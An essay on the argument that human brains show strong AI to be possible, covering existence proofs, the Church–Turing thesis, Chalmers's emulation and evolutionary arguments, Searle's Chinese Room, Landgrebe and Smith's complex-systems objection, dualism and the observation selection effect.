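# Human minds as an existence proof for strong AI, and the definition of general intelligence

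## The argument from human existence and the meanings of "strong AI"

Strong AI is a machine with general intelligence at least equal to a human's. General intelligence is the ability to handle many kinds of problems. A program that can only play chess lacks it, however well it plays, while a person who plays chess badly but can cook, read a contract and find their way through an unfamiliar town has a good deal of it. Researchers disagree about how many kinds of problems the ability must cover and how to measure it. Strong AI is now more often called "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, a term whose definition is just as contested.

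A common argument that strong AI is possible starts from human beings. Brains exist, they consist of ordinary matter, and they produce general intelligence, so a physical thing can evidently be generally intelligent. People who make this argument often call the brain an existence proof, because a single example shows that something is possible, whether or not anyone knows how to make another.

1. Human beings have general intelligence.
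2. Human general intelligence comes from physical processes in the brain.
3. It is possible to build a machine that does what those processes do.

Conclusion: strong AI is possible.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so the disputes are about the premises. Whether premise 1 is true depends on what general intelligence is, although the premise looks like a plain observation. Premise 2 excludes dualism, the view that the mind is something over and above the physical world. The argument depends most on premise 3, which is ambiguous in two places. "Possible" may mean only that no law of nature forbids the machine, or it may mean that human engineers could make one within some reasonable time, which is much harder to show. Doing "what those processes do" may mean going through the same steps as a brain, or only arriving at the same results.

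Something close to premise 3 is as old as the field. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, quotes the 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College, which introduced the name "artificial intelligence". John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed to work from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can, in principle, be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Critics of the argument still complain that its defenders treat this conjecture as a known fact. Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Possible! Really…?* (2019), from an outlet hostile to the idea that minds are computers, restates the argument as two steps (minds are material, and programs can model anything material) and calls the theories behind such reasoning unproven.

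### What an existence proof proves

The term "existence proof" comes from mathematics, where it means a proof that at least one object with a given property exists. Constructive proofs produce the object or give a method for finding it, while others show only that it exists.

The fact that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational has both a nonconstructive and a constructive proof. A rational number is a fraction of two whole numbers, such as 3/4, and √2 is irrational because no such fraction equals it. For the nonconstructive proof, let x be √2 raised to the power √2. If x is rational, then √2 and √2 are an example. If x is irrational, raise it to the power √2. The exponents multiply to √2 × √2 = 2, so the result is √2 squared, which is 2, and x and √2 are an example. One of the two pairs must work, but the proof doesn't show which. A constructive proof gives a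 specific pair, √2 and log₂9. Raising √2 to the power log₂9 gives 3, and log₂9 is irrational because positive whole-number powers of 2 are even and those of 9 are odd, so they can never be equal.

The brain falls between the two kinds of proof. Anyone can point to a brain, which makes it more informative than the argument about x, but doing so supplies no method for building one, as a constructive proof would. The mathematical proofs also concern exactly the kind of object the question asked for, whereas the existence of brains proves only that brains are possible. Extending the conclusion to machines requires premise 3, which the existence of brains does not establish.

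Flight is a natural comparison. Birds have always shown that something heavier than air can fly. People could catch them and measure their wings, and would-be aviators spent centuries drawing machines that flapped. The aeroplane that the Wright brothers flew in 1903 used fixed wings for lift and propellers for thrust, whereas a bird's wings provide both. The brothers learned from birds, especially about balance and turning, but builders who tried to copy birds closely did badly.

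Inspecting a working brain may not yield a design for strong AI, but a builder may not need to copy the brain. Aeroplanes fly without reproducing what a bird's muscles and feathers do. Premise 3, read strictly, is therefore stronger than the conclusion requires. Even if nobody could ever reproduce the brain's processes, strong AI might still be possible by some other route, although the brain would then be much weaker evidence for it. Flight is also easier to verify than general intelligence, because everybody can see whether a machine has left the ground, and there is no test of general intelligence that all sides accept.

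A commenter compared evolution with engineering in *What if Strong AI is just not possible?*, a 2014 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The commenter wrote that birds fly after millions of years of evolution, while engineers had supersonic planes after decades, and made a similar comparison between horses and wheeled vehicles. The commenter conceded that this was "absolutely not an existence proof" and offered it only as a reason to expect that evolution's choice of materials is not the best available.

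Others in the thread disagreed about how much an engineer could learn by looking inside a brain. One held that people might copy a brain, and even improve it a little, but could never understand what evolution had designed. Someone replied that evolution also produced muscle contraction, DNA transcription and the heart's pacemaker, that biologists have worked out a great deal about all of these, and that they could experiment on a simulated brain in the same way. One commenter granted that evolved physical structures tend to be simple but suggested that evolved computation is stranger. This commenter had heard of a circuit for telling "yes" from "no" that was produced by a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by random variation and selection). Some of its transistors seemed only to drain energy, yet the circuit failed without them, and the design did not work on a different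 set of transistors. The commenter was unsure of the story and asked whether anyone there had studied evolved computers.

### "Strong AI" and "AGI"

"Strong AI" was originally the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states, and that the program thereby explains human thinking. Searle (1980) defined it this way in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* and contrasted it with "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. He rejected both parts of strong AI, using the thought experiment now known as the Chinese Room. The label "Searle's strong AI thesis" distinguishes this claim from the later sense of "strong AI", a machine with a certain level of ability.

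A machine could do every kind of intellectual work that people do and still have no mind, so it could be strong AI in one sense and not the other. Searle's case against the thesis allows for this, since he imagines a system whose answers nobody can tell from a native speaker's. He also accepted most of what the argument from human existence requires. He wrote that human beings are machines that think, and that an artificial machine with neurons sufficiently like ours would think too: "If you can exactly duplicate the causes, you could duplicate the effects." He rejected the idea that running a program is enough. Some of his critics suggested that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causal processes thinking requires, and that these devices would deserve to be called artificial intelligence. He objected only that this "trivializes" the project by replacing a precise thesis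 about programs with a promise to succeed somehow. So a person can accept all three premises, provided that "machine" covers any physical device, and still agree with Searle in rejecting the thesis he named.

The term AGI has a separate history. Its first known use is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland for a conference on molecular nanotechnology in November 1997. Gubrud, who was worried about arms races, defined advanced artificial general intelligence as AI that at least equals the human brain in speed and complexity, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include running a mine or factory, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. Such systems did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious.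 Gubrud's criterion was whether they could replace people, which is very different from Searle's concerns.

The name did not spread from Gubrud's paper. Goertzel recalls in an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but soon decided it was better than the alternatives, and he used it for the book and then more widely. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

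### Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

People who defend premise 3 usually have the digital computer in mind. Their confidence in it rests partly on 1936 work by the British mathematician Alan Turing, who asked what a person does when calculating by fixed rules with pencil and paper, and described an idealised machine that does the same.

A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. It follows a finite list of rules, each of which specifies, for a given state and symbol, what symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. A machine needs only two rules to add one to a number written as a row of strokes. Starting at the left end, it moves right past each stroke until it reaches a blank square,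 where it writes a stroke and stops. Machines with longer lists of rules can multiply, sort names or play chess. Turing showed that a single machine can imitate any other if its tape begins with a description of that machine.

A system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete. Strictly speaking, a real computer is not, but only because its memory is limited.

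The Church–Turing thesis, named partly after the American logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could compute by following a definite step-by-step procedure, with no limit on time or paper. Rapaport describes such a procedure, called an algorithm, as a finite set of instructions. Whoever follows them can carry out each one in a finite time, always knows what to do next, and stops when the goal is reached. The thesis is not a theorem, because "definite procedure" is an informal idea and nobody can prove that a formal definition captures it. The main evidence for it is that very different formal definitions agree. Church's lambda calculus and the theory of general recursive functions, due to Kurt Gödel and others, look quite unlike Turing machines, yet exactly the same functions are computable under all three.

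None of this shows that a brain works by following an algorithm, or that a computer can reproduce every physical process. An argument that reaches premise 3 by way of computers must also assume that what the brain does is computable. Any Turing-complete system could then do it, given enough time and memory. Rapaport describes the computability of all cognition as the working assumption of AI. His cautious argument for it is that nobody has yet produced a generally accepted logical or mathematical reason to reject it.

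The phrase "enough time and memory" leaves out a practical problem. One commenter in *What if Strong AI is just not possible?* wrote that even if human beings are computable in theory, it does not follow that anyone can build an equivalent on different hardware under practical constraints. The commenter compared this to running Google on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed in the nineteenth century and never completed.

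### The argument in ordinary speech

The person who began that discussion was considering writing a science-fiction story and wanted to know why strong AI might be impossible. Many respondents rejected the premise. One replied only, "Then you wouldn't exist. Next question?" Another wrote, "We exist. Therefore strong AI is possible", arguing that an exact replica of a human being would be a strong AI unless dualism is true and the replica lacks a soul. Somebody else pointed out that impossibilities have causes, and asked what principle could forbid strong AI while permitting brains and computers, which both exist.

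Another commenter tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind the curt reply. If strong AI is impossible, the commenter argued, intelligence must have a ceiling. There is no obvious reason for that ceiling to lie just above the human level, so it almost certainly lies either far above us or below us, and it cannot lie below us because humans exist. This argument is more ambitious than the one in three premises, since its conclusion is that minds well beyond ours are possible. It also depends on treating the ceiling's position as something like a random draw, and the commenter admitted that there could be non-random reasons for a ceiling close to human ability.

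Dualism came up repeatedly, sometimes as a joke. One participant offered to bet, at better than four to one, that a person in a business suit in a coffee shop away from San Francisco would say that simulating a brain on a computer is impossible. The participant added that most religious believers probably think a human being needs a soul to work properly. Another replied that if souls exist and reasoning depends on them, researchers would have to find out which properties of a material attract one, which suggests that souls would not necessarily rule out strong AI.

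The sharpest objection to premise 3 accepts that brains are physical. A commenter wrote that our existence "only proves that intelligence is evolvable". On this view, whether people can make it remains open, because human brains may be unable to design anything more complex than themselves. Evolution produced intelligence without understanding it, but engineers may need to understand what they are building. One reply was that people should be able to duplicate a physical system without understanding it if they have enough data about it. Another was that people could link a million simulated brains into a team with powers beyond any single designer's. Sceptics asked why a million connected brains should merge into one superior mind, or do better than a million people with email.

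One participant objected that if someone exactly replicated all the features of a human being, "you would have created a human", and that the "A" in "AI" stands for "artificial". One opponent called this a quarrel about words. The defender of the original argument restated the claim that people could make something functionally equivalent to a human being, provided that no input from outside the universe is required. The defender also asked whether the brain's algorithm would count as AI if it ran as a computer program instead of in carbon-based molecules. The answer was "Possibly"; it was a borderline case.

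The word "artificial" needs a definition. Someone elsewhere in the thread observed that a person conceived by artificial insemination is "technically a Strong AI". Human action brought her about, and she is as intelligent as other people. If she counts, strong AI has existed for a long time and the argument is unnecessary. A reply proposed keeping the term for thinking machines whose design departs significantly from any natural one, and calling a brain grown from copied DNA a natural intelligence. Rapaport notes that an artificial flower is not a flower, while a synthetic diamond is a real diamond made in a laboratory. He says AI aims at the second sort of thing, though he prefers "computational" to either "artificial" or "synthetic". He considers human reproduction a well-established way to create an intelligent agent, but one that yields no understanding of cognition. The choice of definition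 affects how much premise 3 claims. Human existence gives the strongest support for a machine that copies a brain in living cells, which is also the machine least like what most people mean by AI. The further a machine departs from that copy, the less support the existence of brains alone provides.

Premise 1 also drew the objection that there may be no general intelligence, in humans or anything else, that a computer could run in practicable time, and that people may have "just a bundle of hacks" that work well enough in a given context. An engineer in the thread used a smartphone as an analogy. Its interface feels simple and consistent, so users suppose that the machinery behind it is simple too, but the consistency took a great deal of complicated work. Similarly, many separate mental tools, tuned over millions of years, could give the impression of a single general intelligence. People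 have used those tools to design chips and write symphonies, which the tools did not evolve to do, but that does not make the set complete. The reply was that nobody had said AGI must work in every context, and that the term only means something about as versatile as humans. Under that definition, premise 1 cannot be false, but it also no longer describes how far human ability extends.

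## Whether a machine could do what a brain does

Premise 2 is that physical processes in the brain produce human intelligence, and premise 3 is that people could build a machine that does what those processes do. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defends a version of both in what he calls the emulation argument. Emulating a brain, in his sense, means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. By "AI" he means artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, which is the same as strong AI.

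- The human brain is a machine.
- People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
- If people emulate it, there will be AI.

Conclusion: absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system in which laws govern the parts and their interactions. Hearts and kidneys seem to be machines in this sense, and he sees no reason to exempt the brain. Under this definition, a machine need not have a designer or work anything like a computer.

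Chalmers supports the claim about capacity partly on theoretical grounds. He holds that a simulation can follow the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that a close enough simulation of those processes would emulate any machine made of them. He also argues that science keeps improving our understanding of biological machines and our ability to simulate them, with no limit in sight. The theoretical grounds show at most that emulation is possible in principle. Simulating every particle in a brain might need more computing power than anyone could ever assemble, so the support for "before long" has to come from the record of scientific progress. Chalmers makes the claim easier to satisfy by letting "before long" mean "within centuries". In 2010 he thought it more likely than not that human-level AI would arrive before 2100, but he said he would be surprised to see it within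 three decades.

The step from emulation to AI is partly a matter of definition, because an emulation reproduces approximate human behaviour. It also requires the assumption, which Searle disputes, that anything that behaves that way counts as AI.

A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a decision that AI is a bad idea, or a campaign to stop the research could do this. Chalmers does not count lack of ability as a defeater, because if a defeater were anything that prevents AI, the argument would conclude only that AI will arrive unless something prevents it. If people are not clever enough to emulate a brain, the claim that they have the capacity is false and the argument fails. Chalmers admits that the distinction is not always clear, because a shortage of resources could count either as an unfavourable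 circumstance or as a missing capacity.

His conclusion is a forecast, which goes further than the claim that strong AI is possible. For the weaker claim, emulation only has to be possible in principle, and defeaters don't matter. A nuclear war might stop people from ever building strong AI without making it impossible.

### Physical, computable, intelligent

Casual versions of the argument often treat three claims as one: that the brain is physical, that a computer could compute what the brain does, and that such a computation would itself be intelligent. A person can accept one of these and reject the next. The physicist Roger Penrose accepts the first claim but thinks the brain does things that no computation can match. Searle accepts the first two but denies that a simulation of the brain would understand anything.

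The claim that the brain is physical requires only that nothing outside the physical world contributes to its workings. Concluding that a computer could compute what the brain does also requires a link between physics and computation. The physical Church–Turing thesis provides that link. In a common form, it holds that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any required accuracy. Chalmers's claim that simulations can follow physical processes as closely as anyone likes is close to this, although he does not require the simulation to run on a Turing machine. The ordinary Church–Turing thesis does not provide the link, because it concerns what a person can work out by following rules.

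The physical thesis is a conjecture that a discovery in physics could refute. In its favour, computers can approximate solutions to the equations physicists use for ordinary matter, including those of quantum mechanics. Quantum simulations can be extremely slow, because the time an ordinary computer needs may grow exponentially with the number of particles, but the thesis doesn't limit how long a simulation can take.

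Mathematics alone cannot settle whether a machine could do what a brain does, because there are many functions that no Turing machine can compute. Every Turing machine has a finite list of rules, so one could in principle put all the machines in a single numbered list. The functions from whole numbers to whole numbers are too numerous for any such list, so most of them have no machine that computes them. Nobody knows whether anything in nature uses one of these functions. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that the standard wave equation can turn a computable starting state into one that is not computable. Their starting state was contrived and less smooth than real waves, and nobody has found a physical process that behaves this way.

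Watching what people do could not reveal an uncomputable process in the brain either. A human life is finite, and the senses can tell apart only finitely many inputs, so a gigantic table could in principle list a suitable response to everything that might happen to a person. Behaviour over a lifetime is therefore computable in a trivial sense. Nobody could compile the table, and the philosopher Ned Block used the example of a machine that converses by looking up stored replies to argue that matching a person's behaviour is not enough for intelligence. But because the table could exist in principle, evidence for an uncomputable process would have to come from a theory of how brains work.

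J. R. Lucas and Penrose tried to use Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that human minds are not computable. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) reaches a related conclusion without the theorem. It claims that at least one human being, placed in a certain simple physical system, cannot be both Turing-computable and sound in a specific technical sense. Soundness usually means, roughly, never asserting anything false, so a defender of computability can accept the result and say that people are not sound.

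Chalmers answers Penrose differently. He argues that even if the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can imitate, those processes are still physical, and engineers might build a device that uses them. He gives the same reply to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that the brain works by following rules for manipulating symbols. The emulation argument does not require AI to be a conventional computer program, or to compute at all. This is a fair defense of premise 3, but if Penrose is right, faster computers and better programs will never be enough. Someone must first discover the process and then learn to use it.

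The argument requires only that the brain be computable at the level of detail that matters to thinking, not that the full physical Church–Turing thesis be true. Neurons are noisy, and the same neuron can respond differently to the same signal at different times. A simulation whose errors were smaller than that noise would probably do as well as a perfect one. So an uncomputable physical process would weaken the case for computing the brain only if it affected thought.

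The remaining claim, that a computer emulation of the brain would be intelligent, depends on what intelligence is. If intelligence is the ability to behave in certain ways, an emulation with suitable inputs and outputs has it by definition. If it includes understanding or consciousness, the claim needs a theory of mind on which the right computation is enough to produce them. Chalmers holds such a theory. He thinks a system with our internal computational structure as well as our behaviour would also have the important inner aspects of a mind. But his emulation argument doesn't depend on this theory, because he stipulates there that only behaviour counts. His reason is that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

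### The Chinese Room

Searle devised the Chinese Room to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although that isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it contained information about restaurants.

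Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass in a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which specify which Chinese symbols to pass back in response to particular shapes. He identifies every symbol by its shape alone. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions". They call the symbols he returns "answers" and the English rules "the program".

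In time he becomes so quick with the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and does not understand a word of the Chinese ones. With the Chinese he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program. The computer has nothing he lacks, so if running the program gives him no understanding of Chinese, it gives the computer none. Searle thinks the same holds for any program. Programs operate on the form of symbols, which he calls syntax, while understanding requires semantics, or meaning. In his view, the symbols in a computer have meaning only for the people who write the programs and read the results.

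According to the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. The reply holds that this whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not. In response, Searle imagines that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head, and works outdoors. The whole system is then inside the man, and Searle argues that he still doesn't understand Chinese and that nothing outside him is left that could.

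Some defenders then say that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and another that understands Chinese. Searle answers that the two are not remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He adds that the only reason to believe in a Chinese-speaking subsystem is that the answers are right, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He argues that a stomach might count as understanding something by that standard, because one can describe it as taking in information, processing it and producing an output.

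Even if the man memorises the rules, a defender of the systems reply can reject Searle's inference that, because the man does not understand Chinese, nothing in him does. If the story is possible, the man can hold a long and sensible conversation in Chinese about hamburgers while having no idea what it is about. Ordinary life contains nothing like this, so our intuitions about it are a poor guide. The comparison with stomachs is also weak, because stomachs do not answer questions about stories. Searle would reply that the symbols are answers only to the people reading them, but that is what the two sides disagreed about in the first place.

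The brain simulator reply is closer to Chalmers's argument. Suppose the program contains no stored facts about restaurants but simulates the firing of every neuron in the brain of a native Chinese speaker who is listening to a story and answering questions. According to the reply, if this machine does not understand the story, neither does the speaker. Searle first remarks that this is an odd defence of his opponents' thesis, since its appeal was that one could explain the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then imagines the man in the room operating a network of water pipes and valves in which each connection corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons, in the Chinese speaker's brain. The man follows rules for opening and closing the valves, and the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the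 man could again carry out the whole procedure in his imagination. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the brain's power to produce mental states.

Searle treats a robot with cameras and limbs the same way. Even if some of the symbols come from a camera and others drive motors, the man inside still sees only symbols. Searle concedes that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be rational, "indeed irresistible", to attribute a mind to it as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he would stop attributing a mind to it if he learned that a program accounted for its behaviour.

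He also argues that we have no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulated rainstorm to drench us or simulated photosynthesis to produce sugar. But some simulations do produce the real thing. A computer simulating an adding machine produces real sums, and one simulating a chess player can beat a human opponent. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes this point about processes that handle information, and he counts cognition among them. The ability to solve problems is much more like addition than like rain, even if understanding in Searle's sense may be more like rain.

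Searle's argument therefore does little to rule out strong AI, if the term means a machine with a certain level of ability. He writes that a system could have human capacities in some area with no mental states at all, as his desk adding machine does. He also accepts that brains are thinking machines, and he does not insist that every thinking machine have neurons. He says that Martians might think with brains made of some other material, and that whether other chemistry would work is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis can happen without chlorophyll. In his view, an artefact needs causal powers equal to the brain's in order to think.

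However, the Chinese room does not show that a program could ever answer as a native speaker does. Searle grants this for the sake of argument, so his story should not persuade anyone who doubts it.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. The revised second edition (2025) keeps the core argument. Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo.

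They start from the observation that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. To engineer human-level intelligence, they say, people would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which would require a model that predicts how the system behaves. They argue that the brain is a complex system and that mathematics cannot model such systems well enough, so no program could reproduce what the brain does. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the case and stresses that faster computers would not help if nobody can construct an adequate model for them to run.

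Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term, contrasting complex systems with logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A jet engine may be very complicated without every part of it being complex in their sense. One mark of a complex system is that it has no stable phase space, which is the set of all the states a system could be in. Two numbers, for position and speed, describe every state of a simple pendulum, but no list made in advance could describe every state of a conversation, because someone may coin a word or bring up a subject that nobody foresaw.

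Complex systems are also non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, watching one case for a long time gives the same averages as watching many cases at once. For example, rolling one die a thousand times gives about the same average as rolling a thousand dice once. Human behavior is not ergodic, because what someone says next may depend on a remark from years ago that nobody else heard. Averaging over many people, or over many years of one person's life, loses that information.

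The absence of a fixed pattern matters for machine learning because a program that adjusts itself to a large set of examples can be expected to do well on new cases only if the examples represent them. Landgrebe and Smith argue that conversation has no stable distribution to draw representative examples from. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they say that a machine can at best partially emulate the mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather.

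Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith have not proved an impossibility. He argues that their conclusion requires that there cannot be a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, but their evidence supports only the claim that nobody currently knows one. He points out that they use phrases such as "existing form of mathematics" where they need the stronger claim. His example of a real impossibility proof is Turing's, which shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, and Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable derivation. They say that the necessary mathematics would be a greater advance than the calculus and that leading physicists have ruled it out. Rapaport objects that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined the calculus either.

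They also compare strong AI to a perpetual motion machine. But a perpetual motion machine conflicts with well-established physical laws, and nobody has named a law that strong AI would break. Pennachin and Goertzel, who edited the book that spread the name AGI, drew this contrast in 2007, in a passage Rapaport quotes.

Rapaport also replies that strong AI does not need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not, and a car that crashed less often and less seriously than people do would be good enough. They expect machines to miss puns and mishandle emergencies, but people do too. Human abilities cover a range, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. It also does not have to follow the same steps as the brain. Rapaport adds that there is no generic brain to copy, so an exact emulation would have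 to be of a particular person, which most AI researchers are not attempting.

I think the existence of human minds supports Rapaport here.

People live among complex systems, including one another, and get by with partial and often mistaken ideas of how those systems work. Human-level general intelligence evidently does not require accurate prediction of everything around it. Landgrebe and Smith can still answer that people cope because they are complex systems themselves, whereas a computer is a logic system. But then they need a reason why only a complex system could cope, and the difficulty of modelling brains is not such a reason.

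The comparison with weather also supports both sides of the argument. Landgrebe and Smith say that the results of any approximate model of a complex system will deviate exponentially from reality. A forecast for a date three months away will certainly be wrong, but a good weather model still produces realistic storms and cold fronts. Likewise, an emulation of a particular woman's brain might soon be thinking about something different from what she is. The emulation would then have failed to predict her thoughts, but this would not show that it had stopped thinking intelligently. Chalmers requires an emulation to reproduce only approximate patterns of behaviour.

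Engineers also build things that they cannot fully model. Rapaport notes that people have built steam engines and computers, which are among Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems beyond exact mathematical analysis. *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the internet, the global economy and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The developers of a language model write a procedure for learning from text, but they only partly understand how the resulting network works.

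A commenter on the post thought that this missed the point. On this reading, Landgrebe and Smith are arguing that training cannot reproduce human intelligence, however well anyone understands it, because no set of data represents it. They are not arguing that people must understand a system before they can build it. This is a better statement of their position, and it makes the steam engine a weaker counterexample, since nobody builds a steam engine by training it on examples. The commenter still wondered whether an approximation might be enough, and whether it might help people create something more intelligent.

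Landgrebe and Smith wrote in their book that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Rapaport observes that ChatGPT arguably does respond this way, though he agrees with them that it does not understand what it is saying. Strong AI in the capability sense requires appropriate responses but not understanding. Success in conversation falls short of general intelligence, but it counts against Landgrebe and Smith's argument, which used conversation as a leading example of what machines could never master.

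### Dualism

Dualists reject premise 2. If some part of human intelligence comes from a non-physical mind, a machine that copied every physical process in the brain could still lack that part. The existence of humans would then not show that a purely physical thing can be generally intelligent.

Only some forms of dualism have this consequence. A person may believe that conscious experience is not physical but that physical causes fully explain what people say and do. On that view, the brain's abilities are still physical, so the view threatens the argument only if strong AI has to be conscious. In the relevant form of dualism, associated with René Descartes, a non-physical mind changes what happens in the brain.

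In 1637 Descartes argued that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it. He added that machines might do some things better than people but would fail at others, because reason is a universal instrument, while a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action. This was a reasonable inference from the clockwork of his day. Programs that converse on almost any subject have since greatly weakened the argument, although a dualist may say that they imitate reason without possessing it.

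Other grounds for dualism, which don't depend on what machines can do, include religious beliefs about the soul and the difficulty many people have in seeing how any arrangement of matter could produce experience. The usual objections to dualism are that injuries to particular parts of the brain take away particular mental abilities, such as speech, and that nobody has found a neuron firing because of something non-physical. Dualists can reply that a damaged brain is like a damaged instrument played by a capable musician, and that nobody has traced every cause in a living brain. These replies keep dualism consistent but are not evidence for it.

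Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence that a non-physical mind intervenes in the brain, although he does not consider the matter entirely settled. He adds that even if such non-physical processes exist, people might be able to emulate them or create them artificially, though this is not obvious. If this kind of dualism were true, the existence of human minds would therefore no longer support strong AI, but this would not prove strong AI impossible.

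Searle accuses the people he criticises of being dualists themselves. If a mind is a program that can run on any suitable hardware, then the physical nature of the brain does not matter to the mind, and he thinks only a kind of dualist could believe that. His opponents can answer that a program always needs some physical device to run it. The same novel can exist on paper or on a screen, but this does not mean that novels have a non-physical part.

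## What human evolution shows about the difficulty of building intelligence

If no non-physical mind intervenes in the brain, then natural selection assembled human intelligence out of ordinary matter, with no designer and no plan. Some philosophers and technologists conclude that intelligence cannot be terribly hard to build. Chalmers calls this the evolutionary argument:

- Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
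- If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.

Conclusion: absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

The second premise rests on evolution's lack of foresight. Organisms vary at random, and some leave more offspring than others. If that was enough to produce intelligence, people should in principle be able to produce it much faster, because they can think ahead. Chalmers admits that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution had supernatural help, a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who believes in such help or luck must deny the first, which he still finds plausible.

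The roboticist Hans Moravec had been making a similar case since 1976. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes his claim that nature's examples of intelligence "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He too made the comparison with flight.

### What engineers can do that evolution cannot

Shulman and Bostrom spell out the steps that such arguments usually leave unstated:

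- Evolution produced human intelligence.
- If it did, then producing human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution.
- If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

They regard the first claim as well established and are willing to grant the last. The step from evolution to engineers depends on optimism about human ingenuity, which needs evidence from outside the argument. Too much optimism also makes the argument pointless, because if AI researchers can solve even problems that natural selection could not, it hardly matters how easily natural selection produced intelligence. Anyone who thinks that intelligence can evolve but that people can't build it will reject this step.

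Engineers have several advantages over evolution. They can select for intelligence directly, whereas natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and a cleverer animal may need more food or take longer to mature. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from an ability to learn. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and much of natural selection acts on contests between parasites and immune systems rather than on intelligence. A species can get stuck with a design that every small change makes worse, even if a much better design exists, while an engineer who notices the better design can switch to it. Engineers can also run their machines on electricity, so they don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell.

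Evolution also had advantages, including billions of years and, by Eric Baum's very rough estimate (cited by Shulman and Bostrom), between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures. These were tested just by living in the real world, and nobody had to understand how any of them worked. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an imagined sceptic suggests that engineers might have to work the way evolution did, testing large populations of machines and adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. The essay replies with data on engines, which show that someone who had forecast aeroplanes by asking when engines would match bird muscle in power for their weight would have been right. That is a good reply about flight, but flight is a single case, and people understood what a wing has to do much better than anyone understands what a brain has to do.

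### The observation selection effect

Shulman and Bostrom's main objection is that evolution's success in producing intelligence is much weaker evidence than it seems that the task was not extremely hard. They compare two scenarios. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually have intelligent inhabitants. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produces human-level intelligence.

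Whether intelligence evolves easily or only rarely, every civilisation that investigates its origins will find that it evolved on its own planet, because planets where it did not evolve have nobody to investigate. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can come only from places with observers to gather it. So the mere fact that we evolved does not obviously tell us how easily intelligence evolves.

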